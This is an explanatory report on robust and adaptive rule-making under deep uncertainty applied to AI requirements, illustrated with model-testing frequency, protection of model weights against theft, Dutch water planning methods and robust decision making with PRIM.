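# Robust and adaptive rules for AI standards under deep uncertainty

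## Why the right strictness of an AI requirement is uncertain

Robust and adaptive rules are ways of regulating a technology whose future nobody can predict with confidence. A robust rule performs acceptably, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. An adaptive rule changes as new information arrives, in ways its authors planned from the start. Both ideas come from decision making under deep uncertainty, a branch of policy analysis applied most often to water supply and climate adaptation. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) counts the RAND Corporation and the Dutch research institute Deltares among the field's core contributors. AI poses the same kind of problem, because legislators, standards bodies and AI companies have to decide now how much to demand of AI systems, and the right amount depends on what those systems will be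 able to do years from now.

### Requirements and stringency

A requirement is anything a developer or user of AI must do. Some requirements are legal duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must ensure an appropriate level of accuracy. An engineer cannot test for "appropriate", so a technical standard has to turn the duty into a measurement. A hypothetical standard might allow the software to misjudge at most 3% of a specified set of 10,000 past applications.

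Companies also set safety requirements for themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that ties some of its safety commitments to thresholds, one of which is AI dramatically accelerating progress in AI development. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, notes that Anthropic told prospective investors in 2026 that it might be about to meet that threshold.

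Stringency is how much a requirement demands, and so how much it costs to meet. The hiring standard becomes more stringent if its permitted error drops from 3% to 1%. The developer then needs better data and more testing, and some products never reach the market.

### Why stringency depends on the capability trajectory

The capability trajectory is how AI abilities change over time, including the speed of change and any jumps. It matters a great deal to a requirement that guards against dangerous abilities, but little to the hiring standard, because better models only make the 3% easier to reach.

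Suppose a law requires a developer to have outside experts test its strongest model for such abilities every twelve months. The developer keeps improving the model in the meantime. If the measured ability doubles every *d* months and tests are *T* months apart, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) between tests.

| Doubling time of the ability | Growth between yearly tests | Growth between monthly tests |
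|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 1.03 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 1.06 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 1.12 times |
| 3 months | 16 times | 1.26 times |

The yearly test is a light requirement, and in the slowest case it is good enough, because last year's result is still a fair guide to this year's model. In the fastest case, the model in use just before the next test is sixteen times as able as the one the experts examined, so their result is nearly useless. Monthly tests would be frequent enough for that speed. But if progress were slow, the developer would pay for twelve examinations a year, each of a model about 3% better than the last. Testing is also among the less burdensome requirements a rule can impose. Ball, in Hyperdimensional, worries about policies that would ban AI progress in fields such as biomedicine, where excess strictness means that some treatments are never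 developed.

The arithmetic assumes smooth growth, but real trajectories have jumps. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that a model's average error in training falls predictably as developers add data and computing power, but the particular skills it acquires do not emerge as predictably. Their example is OpenAI's o3 model, which solved over 25% of the problems in a hard mathematics benchmark on which earlier models had solved 2%. They conclude that regulators who wait until they understand a system may no longer be able to intervene effectively, much as border closures do little once an epidemic has spread. This is a good argument for acting early where harm spreads fast and is hard to undo, but it is weaker where harm builds slowly enough for someone to correct the rule. It also does not determine how strict the early action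 should be.

Even the current pace of AI progress is hard to see from outside AI companies. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks grow, and that policymakers struggle to judge it because most of the research happens inside the companies.

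### How far informed people disagree

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible.

Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. These milestones differ, since an AI could outperform every expert before it had taken over their work, but both guests also estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert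 before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil said 10 to 20% in the conversation, though Patel gives his figure as around 20%.

Most of that gap comes from one mechanism, the software-only singularity. Better AI systems use a fixed stock of computing power and a roughly fixed stock of data more efficiently to do AI research, the research yields better systems, and the loop repeats. If the loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it stops, ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to give this a high probability. Patel's case for expecting something like it is based on mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem within about three years. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which current systems excel, because a company can check whether a new training recipe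 works without a theory of why it works.

The best evidence on this point is inside the companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent months with Anthropic's internal data and staff. As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues summarise it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), METR's central estimate is that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

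Others read the public data differently. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own researchers' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the models completed real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about sixteen at OpenAI, the latter after Naam's correction for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises a further doubt from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who argue that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before, so a rise in spending could explain much of the recent speed. These findings can all be true, because a model may handle tidy tasks that last hours but fail at messy ones that last minutes. Nobody outside the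 companies can yet tell which kind of task limits the pace of research.

Forecasts also change faster than laws do. On 16 August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. By 10 November, every author expected in the next update that a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that a company would prefer to its whole human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027. Under even the most aggressive of their August models, there had been less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now inferred from METR's report. A legislature that had used the August forecast to decide how strict a requirement should be would have needed to reconsider within three months.

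One person's uncertainty can cover most of this range. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. One of his biggest uncertainties is AI self-improvement, which might die out for lack of computing power or "go vertical".

### Deep uncertainty and ordinary risk

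A casino faces ordinary risk at the roulette table. Nobody knows where the ball will land, but everyone agrees on the possible results, their probabilities and their payouts. An insurer with good accident records is in nearly the same position.

Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016), in *Coping with the wickedness of public policy problems*, say that deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works and where its boundaries lie, which outcomes matter and how much, or how likely the different inputs are. Their definition also covers decisions that people make over time in interaction with the system, which cannot be considered independently of one another.

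AI requirements meet every part of this definition. People disagree about how the system works. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Arvind Narayanan defends the view that AI is a "normal technology", but only until a discontinuity such as self-improvement occurs. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether that discontinuity is close, and averaging 20% and 50% into 35% would not reconcile their accounts of how research works. People also weigh the outcomes differently. One legislator fears a catastrophe, while another worries that a strict rule would delay new medicines. The requirement can also change how AI develops. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that nobody deliberately slows development, but a strict enough requirement would slow it, so the forecast cannot be a neutral input to the choice of rule.

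Mistakes are also serious because, as Kwakkel and colleagues observe, decisions of this type can be hard or impossible to reverse, and they limit what later decision-makers can do.

### Starting from probabilities or from the rule

The traditional way to choose under uncertainty is "predict then act". The parties first agree on the probability *p*ᵢ of each future *i*, then pick the option with the best average result. This is the option *a* that maximises the sum of *p*ᵢ × *u*(*a*, *i*), where *u*(*a*, *i*) is the value of option *a* in future *i*.

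A simplified case shows where this breaks down. Suppose a strict rule costs *C* whatever happens. A light rule costs nothing if progress is slow, but if progress is fast it allows a harm *H* that the strict rule would have prevented. If fast progress has probability *p*, the strict rule is better when *pH* exceeds *C*, or when *p* exceeds *C*/*H*. If the harm is four times the cost, the threshold is 25%. Erdil's 20% then favours the light rule and Kokotajlo's figure of over 50% favours the strict one, so the parties cannot act until they settle a dispute that the best-informed people have not settled. If the harm is twenty times the cost, the threshold drops to 5% and both forecasts favour the strict rule. The disagreement is as wide as before, but it no longer affects the decision. Something like this happened in the November conversation, where, by Patel's account, the two guests agreed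 that a workable plan was needed on either view.

"Agree on decisions" reverses the order. The parties start from an option already under consideration, look for the conditions in which it would fail, and only then ask how plausible those conditions are. Helgeson illustrates this with the reservoirs that supply Boston. The option was to leave the reservoirs as they were, and the goal was to meet the city's full demand for water with 95% reliability in any given year. Analysts modelled reliability as a function of rainfall and temperature and found the line at which it fell below 95%. Climate scientists then had to judge only which side of that line the future climate was likely to fall on, a fairly simple question that did not require a detailed forecast.

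The same steps apply to the yearly model test. Suppose the parties agree that a test result stays useful until the model is four times as able as the one the experts examined. By the formula above, yearly testing becomes too infrequent once the doubling time drops below six months. People who disagree as widely as Erdil and Kokotajlo about an intelligence explosion might still agree on the narrower question of whether the doubling time will drop that low.

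The parties might also find that they now disagree about what to measure, which they have to settle before they can say whether the rule is failing. According to Naam, METR's chart shows the length of tasks AI can complete rising from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026. That is about a dozen doublings in six years, or one every six months or so, which is almost exactly the threshold at which the yearly test fails. But Naam also reports that the length of real tasks completed inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than that trend implies.

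Helgeson describes the method's drawbacks. A simple division into "works" and "fails" treats a narrow miss the same as a disaster, and a threshold that suits one option may be wrong for another. Full robust decision making, which tests proposed rules in many simulated futures, addresses some of these problems. Even the simple version helps anyone drafting an AI requirement avoid relying on a forecast. A rule based on a forecast loses its justification when the forecast changes, and the forecasts of 2026 changed within a season.

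A rule has to work whether AI develops faster or slower than its drafters expect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, calls a plan bad if it assumes more time than a fast trajectory would allow, and equally bad if it relies on decisive events in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. Drafters can try to meet that test with one fixed rule that works in most futures, and accept that it will sometimes be too strict. They can prepare to recover quickly from harm they fail to prevent, which makes sense only where recovery is possible. Or they can write a rule that tightens or relaxes in response to signals agreed in advance.

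Existing frameworks come close to the last of these but leave out the signal. Kolt and colleagues found that prominent frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, have procedures for amendment but do not specify what information should trigger one, though they do not consider this openness necessarily a defect. A rule with agreed signals would fill the gap, provided that somebody sees the signal in time, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubts. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz relays Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and his fear that present risk assessment and governance methods would not reveal the danger until it was too late.

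## Resistant, robust, resilient and adaptive strategies

*Adapt or Perish* (Walker, Haasnoot and Kwakkel, 2013) lists four ways to plan under deep uncertainty. Resistance means planning for the worst possible case. Resilience means making sure the system can recover quickly, whatever happens. Static robustness means reducing vulnerability over the widest possible range of conditions. Dynamic robustness, also called an adaptive strategy, means planning to change over time in case conditions change.

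Walker (2015), in a later paper also titled *Adapt or Perish*, points out that these categories overlap. They can still lead to very different requirements, for example for protecting model weights against theft.

### Four rules for protecting model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they encode the model's abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on them because anyone who steals them needs little besides computing power to run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

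RAND grades defences on five security levels. *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, explains the scale by type of attacker. A level 1 system can just about hold off amateurs, level 3 corresponds to criminal syndicates and malicious insiders, and level 5 corresponds to a state that has made the developer a priority target.

Suppose a legislature wants to require developers of powerful models to protect their weights. It could write any of these hypothetical rules:

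| Strategy | Rule |
|---|---|
| Resistance | Meet security level 5 before training begins. |
| Static robustness | Maintain one fixed set of safeguards that helps against many kinds of thief, whatever the model can do. |
| Resilience | Detect and report any theft within 24 hours, and keep a rehearsed plan for limiting and repairing the damage. |
| Dynamic robustness | Start with the fixed set of safeguards, then move to level 4 and later level 5 when the model reaches stated scores on a test of dangerous abilities. |

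Walker objects that resistance is likely to be very costly and may still fail because of surprises. RAND's examples of work towards stopping the strongest attackers illustrate the cost: completely isolated networks, special hardware that runs a model without exposing its weights, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the building. Limiting the data rate works because weights are large. If the only connection to the outside carried one megabit per second, copying two terabytes would take about 185 days. But the same limit would restrict how many customers the model could serve. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop and deploy. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk estimates that most leading developers are only between levels 2 and 3. According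 to the newsletter article *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn level 5 into a standard that companies can adopt. Until it succeeds, the resistance rule is close to a ban on offering powerful models online.

The surprise could be a thief who steals the techniques used to build models instead of the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) examines this kind of theft, which can happen through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It reports that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole two years' worth of techniques could match a model's performance using an eighth of the computing power. A developer could therefore spend heavily on guarding the weights and still lose much of their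 value.

The fixed set of safeguards could come from RAND's list of eight urgent priorities. Developers would keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access, harden the software through which others use the model, run a programme against insider threats, and pay outsiders to simulate attacks. RAND thinks most of the eight are feasible within about a year. They are useful against both criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, and worth having whether AI progress is fast or slow, so the legislature can require them without agreeing on a forecast. But the rule stays the same when the model changes, and safeguards that suit a model nobody much wants to steal may be far too weak once a foreign state wants the model badly.

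The resilience rule is difficult for a different reason: nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The rule therefore has to plan for the recovery of whatever the thief might damage. If the stolen model is good at breaking into computers, the plan might include repairing the flaws it could exploit in hospitals and power networks, and restoring the services it disrupts. Walker says that this strategy accepts short-term pain. That is tolerable if it means a few days without online banking, but much less so if the model could help someone cause a pandemic. RAND calls planning for harm after a theft important but leaves it outside the scope of its work, so its security levels don't help in writing this rule.

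### Signposts and triggers

The adaptive rule in the table depends on a signpost and triggers. A signpost is something people monitor to see whether a plan is still working or whether its known weaknesses are starting to matter. A trigger is the critical level of a signpost, or sometimes an event, at which an agreed response must begin. The rule's signpost is the model's score on the test of dangerous abilities, and its triggers are the stated scores. A confirmed attempt by a foreign state to steal the weights could be another trigger.

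Triggers can also relax a rule. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is publicly available, and that the right level of security depends partly on whether comparable abilities are available elsewhere. The legislature could therefore let a developer return to the basic safeguards once anyone can download an equally capable model.

The trigger for changing a rule is different from the tipping point, at which the present rule stops meeting its objective. According to the glossary in Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019), *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, the change should start before the tipping point, by more than the time needed to carry it out. This condition is hard to meet when protecting model weights. If level 5 takes five years to build and the trigger comes only two years before a state is ready to steal the model, the protection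 arrives three years late.

One remedy is to do the slow work before any trigger is met. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may eventually need the highest levels of protection for their techniques to plan now for the measures that take longest, such as secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks. A staged rule for weights could require the same preparation from the first day, so some of its requirements would be fixed while others changed. The legislature could also add the 24-hour reporting duty from the resilience rule.

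### Performance across futures and recovery after a shock

Robustness and resilience are easy to confuse because both describe coping well with trouble. Marchau and colleagues define a robust policy as one that "can keep on meeting the desired objectives" as the situation changes, and a resilient policy as one that "can resume meeting the desired objectives" reasonably quickly after a shock.

To see resilience, draw a graph with time along the bottom and performance up the side. Suppose criminals use a stolen model to attack a country's essential services, and let performance, *P*(*t*), be the share of those services that work normally on day *t*. The line runs level at 100%, drops on the day of the attack, and climbs back as engineers make repairs. One would measure how far it drops, how long it takes to return, and the total loss, which is the area between the line and 100%:

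*L* = ∫ (1 − *P*(*t*)) d*t*, from the shock to full recovery.

If one country's line drops to 60% and climbs steadily back to 100% over 30 days, the loss is half of 40% times 30, which is equivalent to six days with everything shut down. If a second country's line drops only to 80% but takes 90 days to recover, the loss is nine days. The second country withstood the attack better but lost more overall because its repairs were slow. A rule based only on the depth of the drop would rank the two countries in the wrong order.

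To show robustness, the graph needs one line for each plausible future. The vertical axis is now the chance that the weights stay safe over the following year, and a horizontal line marks the lowest chance the legislature will accept. Under the fixed set of safeguards, every line starts above this minimum. A line might stay above it for a decade if progress is slow, but fall below it in the second year if progress is fast, because the model becomes more valuable to steal and attackers have better tools. The point where a line crosses the minimum is the tipping point. Under the staged rule, the lines also fall at first, but each should turn upward when the stricter safeguards take effect. If the lead time is too long, a line will fall below the minimum before it turns upward.

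The measures here are the share of futures in which the rule stays above the minimum, how far it falls short in the others, and its regret compared with the best available rule. A second graph is needed for cost, because the level 5 rule might look excellent on the first graph and still be the most expensive option in nearly every future.

The evidence also comes at different times. Analysts can compare the lines for robustness before anything goes wrong, and they need to, because they use those lines to choose a rule. A recovery curve describes what happens after a particular shock. Drills and simulations can estimate it in advance, but only a real theft would show the actual curve.

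Both graphs also require a choice of time horizon. In *Uncertainty Terminology*, a guide written for a Dutch climate research programme, Kwakkel, Mens and colleagues (2011) note that an event lasting one year is a disturbance in a thirty-year analysis but may be a trend in a much shorter one. If legislators expect to replace an AI rule in three years, a year of weakened protection is a third of the rule's life, so recovery has to be much faster to count as quick.

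### Where authors use the words differently

In robust decision making (RDM), adaptation is one of the main ways to achieve robustness, though people often contrast robust rules with adaptive ones. Marchau and colleagues describe the purpose of RDM as finding "robust adaptive strategies". A rule that changes at the right moments may perform acceptably in more futures than any fixed rule could. Drafters choose between a fixed rule and a changing one, and either may turn out to be robust.

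Kwakkel, Mens and colleagues distinguish system robustness from decision robustness, which helps to explain this. System robustness is the ability of a system to keep functioning under a range of conditions, while decision robustness is how well a decision performs under them. If a government reserves land beside a dike so that it can strengthen the dike later, the system is no more robust than before, because the reserved land doesn't hold back any water today. But the decision is more robust, because the government can respond if the sea rises faster than expected. Similarly, reserving a site and a power supply for an isolated data centre would not protect weights from theft this year, but it would make the decision about how to protect them more robust.

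Walker argues that long-term plans will generally need to be adaptive when uncertainty is deepest, because a static plan works best when people can at least list the plausible futures. He helped create dynamic adaptive planning, so he is an advocate as well as a reviewer. His argument is persuasive where warning signs come early enough to act on, but it does not show that a staged rule is better when a response takes longer to put in place than the warning allows.

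Drafters should distinguish adaptive policies from flexible policies and from adaptive management. In the glossary of Marchau and colleagues, a flexible policy only has to be easy to modify, so a law with a quick amendment procedure and no signposts is flexible but not adaptive. Kwakkel, Mens and colleagues also separate adaptive policymaking, in which planners specify the monitoring and the responses in advance, from adaptive management, which is mainly about learning through experiments. A regulator that tried two kinds of security inspection on different developers to see which found more faults would be practising adaptive management. STOWA's *Robustness of fresh water*, a guide from a Dutch water research body, says that flexibility also requires a governing system that can plan, prepare and carry out changes at little extra cost and without much public resistance.

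"Resilience" is harder to define, because its definitions disagree about what has to survive and how much of the response to include. Researchers on social and ecological systems commonly define it as a system's capacity "to absorb disturbance and reorganize while undergoing change" and still keep essentially the same function, structure, identity and feedbacks. Kwakkel, Mens and colleagues quote this definition but keep only function from that list, because they doubt that the rest is necessary for adapting to climate change. If a hospital switched to paper records after an attack and went on treating patients, it would have kept its function but changed its structure, so the two definitions could disagree about whether it was resilient.

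Engineers may define resilience more broadly still. Mijic, Dobson and Liu, in *Towards adaptive resilience for the future of integrated water systems planning*, consider a system's ability to "absorb, recover from and adapt to adverse events". That covers much of what the fourfold list separates into resistance, resilience and dynamic robustness. Some Dutch flood research instead defines robustness as resistance plus resilience, so which term includes the other depends on the author.

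Walker, Haasnoot and Kwakkel note that people also sometimes use "resilience" to mean autonomous adaptation, in which a system reacts by itself to changes within it, as distinct from planned adaptation, which results from deliberate decisions. If a theft at one AI company led others to tighten their security without being told to, that would be autonomous adaptation. Someone who called it resilience might conclude that the industry was already resilient and needed no rule, while someone using the definition in Marchau and colleagues would ask how quickly the damage from the theft had been repaired. Walker, Haasnoot and Kwakkel complain that the literature on robustness and adaptive plans is scattered across disparate journals, which is one reason such differences in usage persist.

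A law that only required developers to be "resilient" could be read as requiring quick restoration of services, the survival of essential functions, or strong defences as well as recovery. Specifying a measurable requirement, such as the number of hours allowed for detecting a theft, is safer.

### Three approaches to Dutch fresh water

Dutch researchers have applied resilience, robustness and exploratory modelling approaches to planning fresh water supplies. The resilience work concerned a different area from the other two, so the comparison is not controlled, but it does show how much the choice of approach affects the kind of advice planners receive.

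The resilience work covered the area around Groot Wilnis and Vinkeveen, drained peat grassland about 2.5 metres below sea level. The researchers collected possible measures from existing plans and interviews, then asked seven stakeholders and experts to score a shortlist on six principles. The principles included spare capacity, overlapping functions that can replace one another, and a hierarchy with few layers, so that people can respond quickly. Nearly all the measures for nature improved resilience in the view of most participants, and new marshland scored particularly well. Half of the agricultural measures reduced it, at least slightly. Since farming covers most of the area, the researchers advised planners to pay more attention to resilience in agricultural development. Planners could not use the scores to decide how large any measure should be.

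To assess robustness, the researchers used a computer model of Rijnland, a low-lying farming area that takes in river water during dry summers. They plotted crop losses against drought severity, not time. They treated losses below 5% as ordinary business risk and arbitrarily chose 10% as the level to avoid. Losses first passed 5% when evaporation exceeded rainfall by 250 millimetres. Under a future climate, only two of 35 simulated droughts caused losses above 10%, and none above 25%. The researchers considered the area robust and said that any further measures should target the two worst cases. They acknowledged that setting the 5% and 10% thresholds is a political choice.

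The researchers used exploratory modelling to test the same area under many more combinations of climate, river flow and land use. In 5,000 model runs, they compared keeping the main river inlet always open with keeping it always closed. Farmers' losses were surprisingly similar in both cases. In the worst scenario, the inlet did not have to close when farmers needed the most water, and a small backup supply was enough. Rijnland therefore appeared to need no new measures.

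The researchers did not fully trust that result. Their model was known to underestimate how often the inlet would close, and it did not translate changes in land use into changes in irrigation. It also reset the canals to their normal water level at every step, and the researchers could not find the source of that water in the code. The model seemed to count the backup supply's full capacity twice, once for maintaining the canals and once for irrigation. Every run contained this error, so running the model thousands of times had not exposed it. If the canals were filled first, the shortages on farms could be more severe.

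The researchers concluded that the approaches work best in combination. A workshop on resilience might show that an area needs a water reserve, and a robustness analysis could then determine its size. For stolen weights, a workshop of developers, hospitals and network operators might find that too many people have to approve an emergency response. A model could then estimate the damage from each hour of delay, and so how short the reporting deadline should be.

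## How to test a proposed requirement against many futures

The Dutch researchers did the first half of robust decision making (RDM) when they ran their Rijnland model 5,000 times. In the full method, analysts simulate a proposed rule in many futures, look for what the failures have in common, compare the rule with others, then change it and test it again.

The simulations are a form of exploratory modelling, in which analysts try many sets of assumptions and record what follows from each, without endorsing any of them. They work this way because nobody can check a model of AI in 2030 by waiting for its predictions to come true, which is how people usually come to trust a model. A single run means little, but the pattern across thousands of runs can show which assumptions matter to the decision and which ones people can stop arguing about.

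### Framing the decision and running the model

First, the people involved discuss and list what they cannot control, what they can choose, how they will measure success, and how these things affect one another. RDM analysts call these four lists uncertainties, levers, measures and relationships.

The yearly test of dangerous abilities is a small example, with invented numbers. The lever is how often experts test the model. If they need *r* months to write their report, then just before a new report appears, officials are still relying on a test from 12 + *r* months earlier. If the ability doubles every *d* months, it has grown by a factor of 2^((12 + *r*)/*d*) since that test. The parties agree, as before, that a result stops being useful once this factor passes four, so the rule fails whenever 12 + *r* is greater than 2*d*.

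Nobody knows *d* or *r*, so the parties settle on ranges of 3 to 24 months for the doubling time and 0 to 6 months for the report. They also include the price of a test, from $100,000 to $2 million, in case it matters. The analysts spread 4,200 runs evenly over these ranges, and the yearly test fails in 900 of them.

The requirement failed in 21% of the runs, but this does not mean it has a 21% chance of failing. The analysts spread the runs evenly because the parties could not agree on how likely each future was. The share also depends on the range of futures the analysts chose to test. If they had allowed doubling times of up to 45 months, it would have been half as large.

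### Finding the box of failures

The next step, scenario discovery, is to look for a short description of the failing runs. Analysts often use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. They apply it to completed runs, generally hundreds or thousands of them, according to *PRIM*, a page in TMIP-EMAT's software documentation.

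Each run is a point in a three-dimensional plot whose axes are the doubling time, the report delay and the price. The 900 failures are red. PRIM starts with a box that contains all the points. It tries cutting a thin slice, perhaps 5% of the points, off each of the six sides separately, and keeps the cut that leaves the highest share of red points in the box. It then repeats the process on each smaller box. The method is "patient" because the slices are thin, so one bad cut does little damage.

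In this example, the first slices PRIM removes contain the runs with the slowest progress, none of which failed. Cutting on price gains nothing, because the price of a test does not affect whether its result is out of date. The parties can therefore leave price out of their discussion, at least for this measure.

Analysts judge a box by its coverage, the share of all failures that lie inside it, and its density, the share of runs inside it that fail.

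| Box | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time under 9 months | 1,200 | 900 | 100% | 75% |
| Doubling time under 7.5 months | 900 | 825 | 92% | 92% |
| Doubling time under 6 months | 600 | 600 | 67% | 100% |
| Doubling time under 9 months and report delay over 3 months | 600 | 525 | 58% | 88% |

Shrinking a box usually raises its density and lowers its coverage, so the analyst has to decide how far to shrink it. Someone who wants an early warning should prefer the 9-month box, which misses no failures but includes 300 runs in which the rule works. Someone who wants to persuade a sceptical legislature that the rule is inadequate might prefer the 6-month box, in which the rule always fails. The box with two conditions has lower density and lower coverage than the 7.5-month box, so the second condition complicates the description without making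 it more accurate.

The boxes appeal largely because they are easy to read. But Arzamasov and Böhm (2019) warn in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* that PRIM may give poor results when a model has many inputs and each run takes a lot of computing. The edge of the failing region may also be slanted, which a box can only approximate. Here the critical doubling time rises from six months if the experts report at once to nine months if they take half a year. The formula shows that immediately. PRIM becomes useful when a model has thirty inputs and nobody can see the answer from the equations.

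### Comparing and changing the rules

The analysts now put other rules through the same 4,200 futures. More frequent testing reduces the number of failures, but by less and less:

| Rule | Tests per year | Failing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly test | 1 | 900 |
| Half-yearly test | 2 | 300 |
| Half-yearly test, report due within one month | 2 | 92 |
| Quarterly test | 4 | 75 |
| Monthly test | 12 | 8 |

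Moving from one test a year to two prevents 600 failures, while moving from four to twelve prevents only 67 and the developer has to pay for eight more tests. Under RDM, the parties still have to judge whether preventing failures in those futures is worth the extra cost, and they may reasonably disagree.

The third rule in the table was not among the original options. People tend to think of such a rule after they look at the failures and notice that slow reports make them more common. If the experts can meet the one-month deadline, two tests a year are nearly as good as four without a deadline. Revising the options is the last step of RDM, and often the most valuable. The revised rule then goes back into the simulation, because a change that prevents one kind of failure may cause another.

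A climate study that David Robalino and Robert Lempert published in 2000 shows the whole cycle at a realistic scale. They compared four policies: doing nothing, a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a tax combined with subsidies. Their model had thirty uncertain inputs. They assembled 1,611 futures that all reproduced the economic record since 1950, but whose emissions by mid-century differed by up to a factor of ten. The tax alone did best where climate damage was low and new technology spread easily. The combination did best elsewhere, and where it did not, its regret (the gap between its result and the best available) was fairly small.

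The researchers had based this conclusion on only six of the thirty inputs, so they had a computer search the other twenty-four for a plausible future that would refute it. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. Anyone testing an AI requirement should do the same, because analysts who stop once the results look right may miss the futures in which their preferred rule fails.

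### Four ways to rank three rules

Someone still has to choose a rule after the runs are finished, and "performs acceptably over a wide range of futures" can mean several things. Suppose a legislature is considering a light, a middle and a strict rule. The table gives each rule's total loss in three futures, counting the harm the rule fails to prevent and the cost of complying with it. The numbers are invented, and lower is better.

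| Rule | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| Middle | 5 | 7 | 20 |
| Strict | 12 | 12 | 14 |

A cautious legislator might look only at the worst case. The largest losses are 40 for the light rule, 20 for the middle rule and 14 for the strict rule, so this legislator would choose the strict rule.

Another legislator might want to avoid a choice that looks foolish afterwards, and so minimise the largest regret. The lowest possible losses are 2 if progress is slow, 7 if it is steady and 14 if it is fast. Subtracting these from the entries in each column gives the regrets:

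| Rule | Slow | Steady | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 3 | 26 | 26 |
| Middle | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Strict | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The middle rule is now best. The strict rule does worse here because it is so expensive when progress is slow, a cost that the worst-case measure leaves out.

The middle rule also has the lowest average loss if all three futures get equal weight. Its average is about 10.7, compared with 12.7 for the strict rule and 17.3 for the light one.

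The measure closest to the ordinary meaning of "robust" is the number of futures in which the loss stays within an acceptable limit. RDM analysts commonly use some version of it. Here the answer depends entirely on the limit:

| Highest acceptable loss | Light | Middle | Strict | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 future | 0 | 0 | Light |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Middle |
| 15 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Strict |
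| 25 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Middle and strict tie |

Each of the three rules is the most robust at some limit, so an adviser who chooses the limit after seeing the table can recommend any of them and truthfully call it robust. The parties should agree on the measure and the limit before the analysts run the model, and ask to see the results at nearby limits too. They can also apply the limit to regret instead of loss. If the highest acceptable regret is 6, the middle rule passes in all three futures and each of the others passes in two.

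All three are fixed rules. A staged rule would add a fourth row, and the next section works out its losses.

### How safe a self-driving car should have to be

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) is the fullest application of this approach to an AI safety standard. It describes a model that estimates annual road deaths with and without self-driving cars. Users supply assumptions about how quickly people adopt the cars, how safe the cars are at first and later, whether owners can upgrade them, how much people drive, and how much safer ordinary cars become. The model is exploratory, so it does not predict any of these things.

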